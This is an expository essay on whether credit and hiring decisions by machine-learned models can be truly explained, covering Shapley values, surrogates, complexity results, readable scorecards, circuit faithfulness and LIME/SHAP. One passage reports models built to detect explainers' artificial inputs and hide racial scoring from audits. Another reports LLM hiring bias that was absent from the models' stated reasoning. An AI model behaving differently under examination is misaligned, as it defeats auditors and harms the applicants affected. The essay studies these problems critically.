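
On this scorecard, the 20 points for utilisation don't depend on anything else in the file. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a conventional scorecard treats utilisation of 85% the same way in a spotless fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent overdue accounts. Machine-learned models can treat it differently in the two files, which is part of their appeal to lenders but also makes it harder to tell how much each factor contributed to a decision.

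Suppose the lender adds a rule that deducts 40 points from anyone who has opened a new card in the past six months and is also using more than 80% of their credit limits. Neither condition alone leads to a deduction, but Dana meets both. Shapley values, the game-theory method behind SHAP, add the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change each one makes. If the new card comes first, it changes nothing, and Dana loses 40 points when the high utilisation is added. In the opposite order, she loses the 40 points when the new card is added. Each condition is therefore assigned 20 points of the deduction. Without the new card, Dana would have had 40 more points, but she might reasonably conclude from the Shapley values that she would have had only 20 more.

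If the rule instead subtracts 40 points when one or both conditions are present, the Shapley values for a case with both are again 20 and 20, but removing just one condition restores nothing. The same pair of values can therefore occur whether removing one condition restores all the lost points or none of them.

Sudjianto and Burakov prove a similar result about how much a lender learns about default from one entry in a file when it already knows the rest. If two entries duplicate each other, the lender learns nothing from adding either one to the other, even though the pair is informative. If two entries are informative only in combination, each seems to provide all of the pair's information, so the two amounts add up to twice the true total.

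Combinations also help explain why tests of faithfulness can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the factors that the explanation names and measures how far the model's support for the decision falls. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those factors and measures how much of the support remains. The original rule requires both conditions, but an explanation might name only the new card. Removing the new card cancels the whole 40-point loss, so this explanation does as well as possible on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the new card produces no loss, so it does as badly as possible on sufficiency. An explanation that names both conditions does well on both tests.

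Averages can completely hide how inputs interact. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its output is x₁ × x₂, and a positive output means approval. Whether x₁ is +1 or −1, half the outputs are +1 and half are −1, so they average zero. The average effect of x₁ is therefore zero, and its partial dependence plot would be flat. Yet changing the sign of x₁ reverses the decision for every applicant.

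A summary that ignored direction would show that x₁ matters, since flipping it always changes the output by 2. It would not show whether x₁ helped or hurt a particular applicant, because that depends on her x₂. The formula x₁ × x₂ is also a global account, and it does show this. The lender's 40-point rule is a global account too, and the lender could use it to tell Dana, "You lost 40 points because you had both a new card and high utilisation." In both examples, summarising the model loses the reason, but a global account that keeps the combinations of inputs still contains it.

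A complete account of the model can also leave out the reason for a decision. Some lenders refuse anyone with a bankruptcy, whatever score the model gives them. The CFPB requires these lenders to disclose the specific factor behind such an automatic refusal, and understanding the scoring formula would not reveal it.

### Copies that agree most of the time

If a model is too complicated to read, the lender can study a surrogate instead. Suppose Dana's bank trains a short decision tree to copy its neural network, and the two reach the same decision for 95% of applicants. Among 10,000 applicants, the tree's decision differs from the network's for 500. The 95% figure describes the applicants as a group, and the bank can't identify those 500 people from it or from the tree.

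The errors may also fall mainly on the people who are owed reasons. If the network refuses 5% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time and is wrong about every refusal. The bank should avoid this by measuring agreement among refused applicants separately, but it would again have only an average for that group.

The bank can run both models on Dana's application and see whether they agree. If they disagree, the tree can't explain her refusal. Even if both models refuse her, they may do so for different reasons, such as her income in the tree and her card debt in the network.

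Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a real case of this problem. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model can use race to imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well be such a program. If so, "the program scored you as high-risk because you are black" misdescribes the computation, and a defendant who wanted to challenge the score should look at how COMPAS used age and past offences. The program's effects could still be unfair.

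Rudin also argues that no surrogate can be perfectly faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". That seems right for individual decisions, although a good summary is still useful to someone checking the model as a whole.

### Functions too complicated to apply

The bank has one complete and exact account of its network, the network itself with all its weights. It can use this to recompute Dana's 0.76 in a fraction of a second. Whether it can find the reasons as easily is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

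Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed that one type of model is more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its decisions. They assumed yes-or-no inputs and studied three main questions:

- *Minimum change required*: what is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the decision? This is a form of counterfactual explanation.
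- *Minimum sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of the applicant's inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are? One of their examples is a journal that rejects any paper with more than ten pages and small type, regardless of its content.
- *Counting completions*: if we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval?

All three concern a single case. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added global versions of several such questions. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that settles the decision for every possible applicant, so that the remaining inputs never matter to anyone. The two papers together give these results:

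| Question | Linear (points-based) model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change, one applicant | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Minimum sufficient reason, one applicant | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Minimum sufficient reason, all applicants | Hard (coNP-complete) | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Counting completions, one applicant or all | Hard (#P-complete) | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) |

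"Easy" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. No method is fast in every case for the hard entries, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem but may not be able to find one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete entry would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly. #P covers problems of counting solutions.

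With a points-based model, a sufficient reason is easier to find for one applicant than for everyone. The lender knows exactly how much each of the applicant's inputs contributed, so it can take the largest first until those it has taken guarantee the result. To find out whether a 3-point item could ever matter to anyone, the lender would have to know whether some combination of the other points comes within 3 points of the pass mark, and the number of combinations can be enormous.

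With decision trees and neural networks the order reverses, and the global question is easier. Bassan and colleagues trace this to the fact that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, while a single decision can have a vast number of minimal sufficient reasons. If a rule refuses anyone with at least 20 bad marks out of 40, and an applicant has all 40, any 20 of them are enough to explain the refusal. There are about 138 billion ways to choose those 20. Finding one such set is trivial under this rule, but the choice of which set to put in a letter is arbitrary, much like the choice of comparison group on the scorecard.

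The easier global answer would not help Dana much, because she wants to know which inputs mattered in her case. The minimal global sufficient reason contains every input that could change the decision for at least one possible applicant. For her bank's network, that might be all forty items on her application.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the demand for certainty, requiring only that a set of inputs settle the decision with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a computer can efficiently find a global set that meets this threshold but would fall below it if any input were dropped, even for a neural network. The corresponding task for one applicant remains NP-hard. One difficulty is that adding a fact to an applicant's set, such as a long and steady job, can make her refusal less certain. Averaged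 over all applicants, an extra fact never makes the decision less predictable, so the search is much simpler. But the global guarantee is only an average, so a set that is 95% sufficient across the dataset may be far from sufficient for Dana.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models, such as scorecards, that add up a separate contribution from each factor. If every factor takes one of a few listed values, as on most scorecards, sufficient reasons and minimum changes are easy to compute. Shapley values are easy to compute for the score but hard for the yes-or-no decision, because the decision also depends on a pass mark and so is not a simple sum. That difficulty largely disappears when the points are small whole numbers.

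These results describe worst cases as models grow, so a bank whose model has forty inputs may still be able to answer some of the "hard" questions in practice. The results also depend on which question is asked about the model. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and do not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds that the difficulty depends on which inputs we regard as realistic.

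The results do show that having the whole function doesn't guarantee an efficient way to find the reasons in it. Dana's bank can easily check that she would have got the loan with 3,000 dollars less debt, because that takes one run of the network. To tell her truthfully that no smaller change would have worked, or that her debt and income alone were enough for the application to be rejected, the bank would have to rule out every alternative. That may be infeasible for a large network, unless researchers studying circuits find a much simpler description of what the network does.

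### Inputs that nobody has checked

Even a complete, exact and simple formula can't explain the bank's decision about Dana if the bank didn't record the inputs it used. Her credit file may have changed since the decision, in which case running the formula on today's file would explain a different result.

With a good record, the bank can explain how it got the score, but the score may rest on a data-entry mistake. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. At the same rate, about a third of applications with forty items would contain one. A short scorecard reduces this risk because it has fewer entries to get wrong. An applicant who sees "utilisation: 20 points" also has a fair chance of noticing if the figure is wrong.

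### Models simple enough to read

Rudin concludes that organisations should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and, for serious decisions, use models that people can read. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation is always faithful to the model. One example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone they flag can see why. A man flagged by the first rule can see that his age and sex were enough, and he might think that is a bad reason.

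A readable model also makes the choice of comparison group less important. The second lender can send Dana her whole row of points along with both sets of averages, and she can choose which comparison to make. To send anything similar, Dana's own bank would first have to choose among approximate explanations of its network.

The evidence suggests that modern readable models usually lose little accuracy on data organised into meaningful columns, such as loan applications, but old-fashioned ones can lose a lot. This is a more moderate claim than Rudin's earlier reply to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls a necessary trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for this kind of data.

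Lenders have reason to care about the difference. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on credit data, in which ensembles (combinations of many models) consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so a gain of 4 points might raise it from 75% to 79%. Accuracy also matters to applicants, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid.

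Newer methods recover much of that gain. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of factors. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it gives both an overall picture of the model and exact explanations of individual predictions. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which these machines performed about as well as XGBoost, a leading opaque method. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) describes a method for producing points tables that a person can add up by hand, in many cases with minimal loss of performance compared with opaque boosted models.

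The choice of readable model matters a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets by F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression and XGBoost scored nearly the same, at 0.701 and 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. The paper's own method, a neural network designed to be readable, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and fell 0.064 behind on the other. Its designers had an interest in a good result, and listing the network as interpretable in a table doesn't show that a loan officer could read it.

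Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, which include lending decisions, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. The methods that did the most to keep models small also took much longer to train. A lender may therefore have to try several methods, which costs money, but the expense seems reasonable for a bank that decides thousands of applications a year.

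Financial regulators have not made readability a general requirement. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Managing explanations* that regulators may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided firms have adequate safeguards. The paper also reports advice from international insurance supervisors that insurers could consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex model have limitations.

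Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker proposal in the same paper would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because regulators would not have to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. Dana's bank would have to build the best scorecard it could from the same forty items and publish its error rate next to the network's. If the difference were tiny, the bank would struggle to defend a model whose refusals it cannot properly explain.

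## What mechanistic findings establish about a single output

If Dana's bank keeps its neural network, its engineers may try to understand it better by studying its internal parts. Suppose they find twelve units that respond to heavy borrowing and push the score down. They would like to write to Dana that the bank refused her because she has borrowed too much. To get from the twelve units to that sentence, they have to:

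1. find the units, by showing that they affect the scores of some set of applicants;
2. label them, by working out that they respond to heavy borrowing and not to something that often goes with it;
3. measure how faithfully the units reproduce the network's results across a set of applicants;
4. show that the units were active when the network scored Dana;
5. show that the units made the difference between her 0.76 and a passing score.

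Most research on circuits stops after the third step, and none of those three steps is specifically about Dana. Nearly all of this research is on language models and small image networks, so it shows what can go wrong in this kind of reasoning but not how often that would happen in a bank's scoring network.

### Finding the units and labelling them

Methods for finding a circuit show which parts matter but not what they mean, so *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding a circuit and assigning meanings to its parts as separate phases. The bank's engineers might choose their label by looking at the applicants who activate the twelve units most strongly. If they all have large debts, "heavy borrowing" would be a natural label, but if most have also moved house recently, the units might be responding to that instead. The engineers could find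 out by changing one entry at a time. If they skip this check, their letter could give Dana a wrong reason even though they found the right units.

A correct label doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the signal. For example, the network might count heavy borrowing against people with short credit histories and ignore it in everyone else. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about features, the individual concepts researchers identify in a network's activity. Describing features in isolation doesn't show how the network combines them, which is why researchers look for circuits.

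The size of the parts also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits built from large components stay much the same across the inputs of one task but overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits built from single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one input to the next. Neither kind is ideal for a letter to Dana, because the engineers can't call a circuit "heavy borrowing" if it also turns up in tasks unrelated to debt, and a group of neurons found on other applicants may not be the group that mattered for her. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes circuits with guaranteed stability, adds that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

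### Faithfulness on average and in one case

To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers usually disable everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains, mostly reporting an average. Suppose the bank tests its circuit on 100 applicants, and it recovers the network's full result for 95 of them and none of it for the other five. The average is 95%. As with a surrogate's agreement rate, the engineers can't tell from this figure whether Dana is among the five. They can't even tell that the circuit failed for five applicants, because a circuit that recovers 95% of the result for every applicant has the same average.

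Two papers from 2024 showed that this problem affected well-known circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the circuit for GPT-2's indirect object task, which involves completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit had reported that it kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues made seemingly minor changes to the test, such as disabling connections instead of whole components, or replacing signals with those from another sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

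The percentage of the model's performance that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one sentence and 0.1 points above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. If we average the points first, the circuit recovers 3.5 out of 4.1, or 85%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. The original researchers averaged the points first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by calculating the percentages first. They also found a large spread between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit was faithful on average "but not for many single data points".

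uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for the worst cases. They paired ordinary sentences with altered ones that supplied the replacement signals, and compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's on a million pairs. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. When the two sentences in each pair shared the same place and object, as in the original tests, the average for the indirect object circuit was 0.59. For 99% of pairs it was at most 2.49, but the worst pair reached 8.83.

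The circuit failed on some sentences that looked ordinary. In one, Jacob and Stephen have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The full model correctly predicted that Stephen receives it, but the circuit predicted Jacob. The circuit did especially badly on sentences about kisses and necklaces, perhaps because parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic subjects. If the bank's circuit had a similar gap, it could work well for most borrowers but fail for, say, people who had recently divorced.

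A different circuit was reliable on sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next two digits have to be higher than 94. Its average divergence was 0.08 and its worst was 0.60, and even in its ten worst cases its top answer was valid. So some circuits describe a model reliably across a whole task, and researchers can identify them by checking the worst cases as well as the average.

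uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many cases such a check needs. A random sample of 1,282 is enough to put a ceiling on the divergence of 95% of the population, with 95% confidence. A bank can easily collect that many applications. To find out whether Dana was in the remaining 5%, it would have to run the circuit on her own application, as it would with a surrogate. That is cheap, and the bank has no good excuse for relying on the average instead.

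Both 2024 papers tested circuits that researchers had found in small models by 2023. Researchers have since tried to prove that a circuit is faithful throughout a region of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, and use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any input within a set distance of the chosen examples. Circuits found by ordinary sampling methods stayed within the tolerance throughout the region only 46.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 9.5% of the time on TaxiNet, a real-world image dataset. Circuits found with the proofs did so 100% of the time on every dataset and were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a proven circuit took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling.

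These were small image networks, and the verification software can't yet handle the largest models. A network with forty inputs may be easier to verify. If the bank drew the region around Dana's own application, the guarantee would cover her and anyone with nearly the same details, and it would no longer matter whether the circuit is faithful on average. But the proof would show only that the outputs match, not that "heavy borrowing" is the right label or that no other circuit would have passed the same test.

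### Several circuits for one behaviour

Hadad and colleagues give a toy example in which a six-part network always outputs the second of its two inputs. One part can do this alone, as can two other parts working together. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, and they share no parts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common this is. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as simple logical operations and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total.

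When they repeated the experiment with other networks, none had exactly one such explanation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, lowered the number and might do the same in larger models. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

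Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that this doesn't matter, because an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. That seems a good answer for a developer, but whether it is good enough for Dana depends on what is in dispute. We can describe XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both descriptions give the same result for the same inputs, so the bank would give her the same reason under either. But suppose she suspects that the network inferred her ethnicity from her address and lowered her score because of it. One valid circuit might include a part that tracks ethnicity, while another might lead from address to score without one. The bank's choice of circuit would then determine whether it appeared to have discriminated.

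Later studies reach different conclusions about how serious the problem is in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models for one task, copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and varied only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers think the search methods pick one circuit more or less at random from many interchangeable ones.

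They also found a flaw in the usual way of testing circuits. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected part, including those the search method rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections.

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives less reassuring evidence about what a refused applicant might hear. Mahale combined circuit-analysis settings from published software in 15,840 ways to analyse GPT-2 on the indirect object task. Of these analyses, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into the sort of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the second most common to its late layers.

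Mahale also wrote statements for the person affected, based on Article 86 of the Act. Each began with the part of the input that mattered. Even the simplest kind, which had two possible versions, varied with the analysis used: about 73% of the analyses supported one version and 27% the other, so pairs of analyses led to different versions 39.5% of the time. If a bank based its letter to Dana on one such analysis, there would be a fair chance that an equally competent analyst would have written her the other version.

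Mahale's circuits gave correct answers on different examples, so unlike those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, they were not interchangeable. One likely reason is that many were poor. About a third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Every analysis of circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement to regulators. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the disagreement fell from 73.2% to about 27%. The study covers one model and one task, but it suggests that a circuit small enough for a person to read may not give a stable statement.

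### Whether a part made the difference

If the bank saved Dana's inputs, its engineers can easily check whether the twelve units were active in her case, but that proves little. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, this shows that the twelve neurons helped cause the answers. But when Yavuz replaced their values with values from questions about other capitals, the answers hardly changed. The neurons took nearly the same values whatever the question was, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

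A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose setting the bank's twelve units to zero raises Dana's score from 0.76 to 0.85. If the units have the same values for everyone, the test would also raise approved applicants' scores, and the units can't explain why the bank treated her differently. The engineers should instead give the units the values they had for an approved applicant. They then have to decide which approved applicant to use, the same choice of comparison that arises with a scorecard.

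Yavuz's other experiment comes closer to explaining single answers. In 32 cases across three models, a model had to answer a riddle in two steps. To name the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, the model has to get from the film to Simba, then to Scar. Yavuz copied in the values that twelve neurons had on a simpler question whose answer was the middle step. In 28 of the 32 cases, the model then preferred the middle step, such as Simba, to the right answer. Copying in the values of twelve random neurons never had this effect. This is good evidence about an individual output because it shows that a specific change inside the model would have changed that answer.

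It doesn't show that only those neurons could have done so. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds for scoring networks, it would affect people like Dana, whose 0.76 is close to the cut-off. Several separate groups of units might each have been enough to get her approved, and the engineers would have no obvious grounds for calling one of them the reason.

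Some of the effect also came from disruption alone, because copying values from an unrelated riddle weakened the right answer too. Switching off part of a model can also miss a real contribution. Yavuz cites earlier work in which other parts of a model compensated when researchers disabled the parts that normally performed the task. So if the score stays at 0.76 when the engineers switch off a unit, that unit may still have contributed to it.

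### Tracing one output backwards

All of these tests begin with parts that someone already suspects. An attribution graph, such as those Ameisen and colleagues build, begins with the output and works backwards, which suits an applicant who doesn't know what went wrong.

Researchers first train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the blocks that do much of the model's processing between attention steps. (Attention is how a model draws on earlier words.) The substitute imitates these blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at any time. A person can often work out what a feature responds to, but can rarely do this for a neuron in the original model.

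They then run one prompt through the original model and measure how the outputs of the replacement model's blocks differ from the original's. They add these differences to the replacement model as "error terms" and keep the attention pattern fixed as it was on that prompt. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. Next, they calculate how much each active feature, input word and error term contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. They drop the weak contributions, group similar features together and label the groups.

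The error terms guarantee the exact match, so the match isn't evidence of the explanation's quality. Without them, the best replacement model in that work predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. An error term in the graph shows that something influenced the output at that point, but not what it was. If half the influence on Dana's score passed through error terms, the graph could account for only the other half. The graph also can't show why the model drew on one word and ignored another, because the attention pattern is held fixed.

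The graph is therefore a hypothesis that someone has to test on the original model. *circuit-tracer*, a free software package for making these graphs, lets a user change a feature's value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Dana's bank needs a successful test of this kind as evidence for the last of its five steps.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those capture only part of what the model did. That rate is useful to researchers, who can choose which prompts to write about. But a bank that must give reasons to everyone it refuses would have no satisfying explanation for about three quarters of them.

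Newer methods deal with some of these problems. Labelling features by hand is slow, and *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a way to group them automatically by testing how each one responds to prompts that vary a single concept. On two circuits about capital cities, the simplified graphs had an average "replacement" score of 0.53, so about half of the influence from the input words to the output ran through features and the rest through error terms. Wu and Barez's query circuits use no substitute model, so they have no error terms, but a small circuit recovers only part of the model's performance.

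Franco and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that these circuits fall into recurring families. This offers a possible compromise between one circuit for everybody and one for each case. If the circuits for a bank's applicants also fell into families, its engineers could study each family carefully and then check which one Dana's circuit belonged to. Nobody seems to have tried this with credit decisions.

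### An experiment on hiring

One experiment involves something like a decision about a person. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide whether to invite job applicants for an interview. They varied the race and gender that each application suggested, for instance through the applicant's name. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

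Karvonen and Marks used a simple set of artificial examples to find directions associated with race and gender in the models whose internals they could access. A direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the strength of the pattern tracks the attribute. While a model assessed an application, they reset its activity along those directions to a neutral value. The differences in interview rates were then usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, and the models kept most of their general performance.

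Suppose an employer uses one of these models without the correction, and it rejects a man called Tom. Of 100 men with applications like his, the model invites 40, but it invites 52 when the same applications carry women's names. If changing the name never turns an invitation into a rejection, 12 of the 60 rejected men would have got an interview as women. Tom can conclude there is roughly a one in five chance that he was rejected because of his gender. That may be enough to make him complain, but it doesn't establish why he was rejected.

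The true figure could be higher. If 15 men lose an interview because of their gender and 3 gain one, the gap is still 12. Similarly, a gap of nearly zero after the correction doesn't prove that gender no longer affects anyone's outcome, because ten men might gain an interview by it while ten others lose one.

The employer can learn more by rerunning Tom's application with the gender direction neutralised. If the model now invites him, that is evidence about his case. The employer should try neutralising some random directions as well, because almost any disturbance might change the result for a candidate near the cutoff. It should also check that the gender direction doesn't carry other information, such as the kind of job a person has done.

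Changing the name on Tom's application would be a simpler test and require no knowledge of the model's internals. But Karvonen and Marks found that models can also infer race and gender from subtler clues, such as the colleges people attended. It's hard to remove every such clue without making it a substantially different application. The mechanistic method has an advantage over external testing here, because resetting the model's internal estimate of Tom's gender can deal with all the clues at once.

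### Forbidden grounds and disputed cases

The hiring experiment suggests that mechanistic findings are most useful for showing that a model generally relies on a factor it shouldn't use. If resetting one direction removes most of a 12-point gap, the model was almost certainly using something along that direction. The employer then has good reason to repair or withdraw the model, even without being able to tell which candidates were affected.

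It's harder to show that a model doesn't use a forbidden ground. If resetting the direction for ethnicity has no effect on a lender's scores, the network may still represent ethnicity elsewhere, or other parts may have compensated. The lender's case is stronger if it has also compared results between groups, tried several ways of finding the direction, and looked at the worst cases as well as the average. Even then, its evidence is about the model's general behaviour, so an unusual applicant could still be an exception.

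Investigators can also use general findings to decide where to look when somebody disputes a decision. Suppose an audit of the bank's network has already found units that track the ethnic make-up of an applicant's neighbourhood. When Dana complains, the engineers can give those units the values they had for approved applicants with similar finances, and score her again. If her score rises above 0.80, and similar changes to random units don't have that effect, an officer has a specific and serious suspicion to investigate.

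If her score doesn't change, the officer should still check her file, because none of these tests can show whether the card debt listed there is hers.

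## What explanations of single decisions can and cannot prove

Dana's bank could set aside its twelve units and use a method that starts from her own application, such as LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual. Such a method at least describes her case. But we should test these methods as strictly as circuits and surrogates, and they have serious faults of their own.

### Explanations that conflict, shift or deceive

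*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, much of which dates from 2018 to 2024. Krishna, Bordt and their colleagues found that different methods tend to give widely varying explanations of the same output, and that the results depend on settings someone has to choose. With LIME, for instance, the bank must decide how much the altered copies of Dana's application can differ from the original. There is no single correct setting, so the bank could try several and send her the explanation it liked best. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that these methods fail to serve their purpose when the parties have opposed interests, as a lender and a refused applicant often do.

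A dishonest lender could even design a model to mislead LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial applications, which tend to look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a model that detects the artificial applications and treats them differently. The model might score real people by race and artificial ones by income, and the explanation would then list only income. Günther and colleagues add that auditors struggle to check local explanations afterwards.

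Explanations can also change even when nobody is being dishonest. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that a slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation even if the output stays the same, so two applicants with nearly identical files and scores might get different reasons. Leonelli also objects that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. That objection is fair for LIME, whose weights come from a separately fitted formula, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual that the bank has checked by running the network, because the check shows what the network itself does.

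### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues attribute these problems to the attempt to explain an arbitrarily complicated function one point at a time, and they don't think better tools would solve them. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if the model is already simple. They prove one version of this conjecture, for tabular data, which required them to define "useful."

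Suppose Dana knows only what kind of model the bank uses, and let F be the set of all models of that kind. Once she learns her score, she can rule out every model in F that would have scored her differently, which leaves F_predict. The explanation lets her rule out any remaining model that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is *informative* if it also narrows down how the model could score other applicants. Formally, for large enough random samples of other applicants, there must be some chance that the models in F_explain allow fewer combinations of scores on the sample than the models in F_predict.

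If a model is linear, Dana can work out everyone else's score from her own score and how fast it changes with each input. But if the model may also have wiggles too small to affect any score noticeably, the rate of change at her exact position could be almost anything, so she can't infer anything from it about anyone else's score.

The same pattern holds for other methods. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but become informative once the depth has a known limit. Anchors are rules, such as "debt above 5,000 and under two years in the job", that usually lead to the same result. They follow the same pattern as SHAP values unless the rule has no exceptions. A counterfactual is informative for every kind of model studied if it is guaranteed to be the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, because Dana then knows that anyone who differs from her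 by less than that is also refused. Software normally searches for a small change without proving that it is the smallest. For a neural network, proving that a rule has no exceptions or that a change is the smallest takes a lot of computation.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, provided the rules don't overlap). This gives some mathematical support to Kästner and Crook's complaint that explanations of single outputs don't provide an understanding of the whole model.

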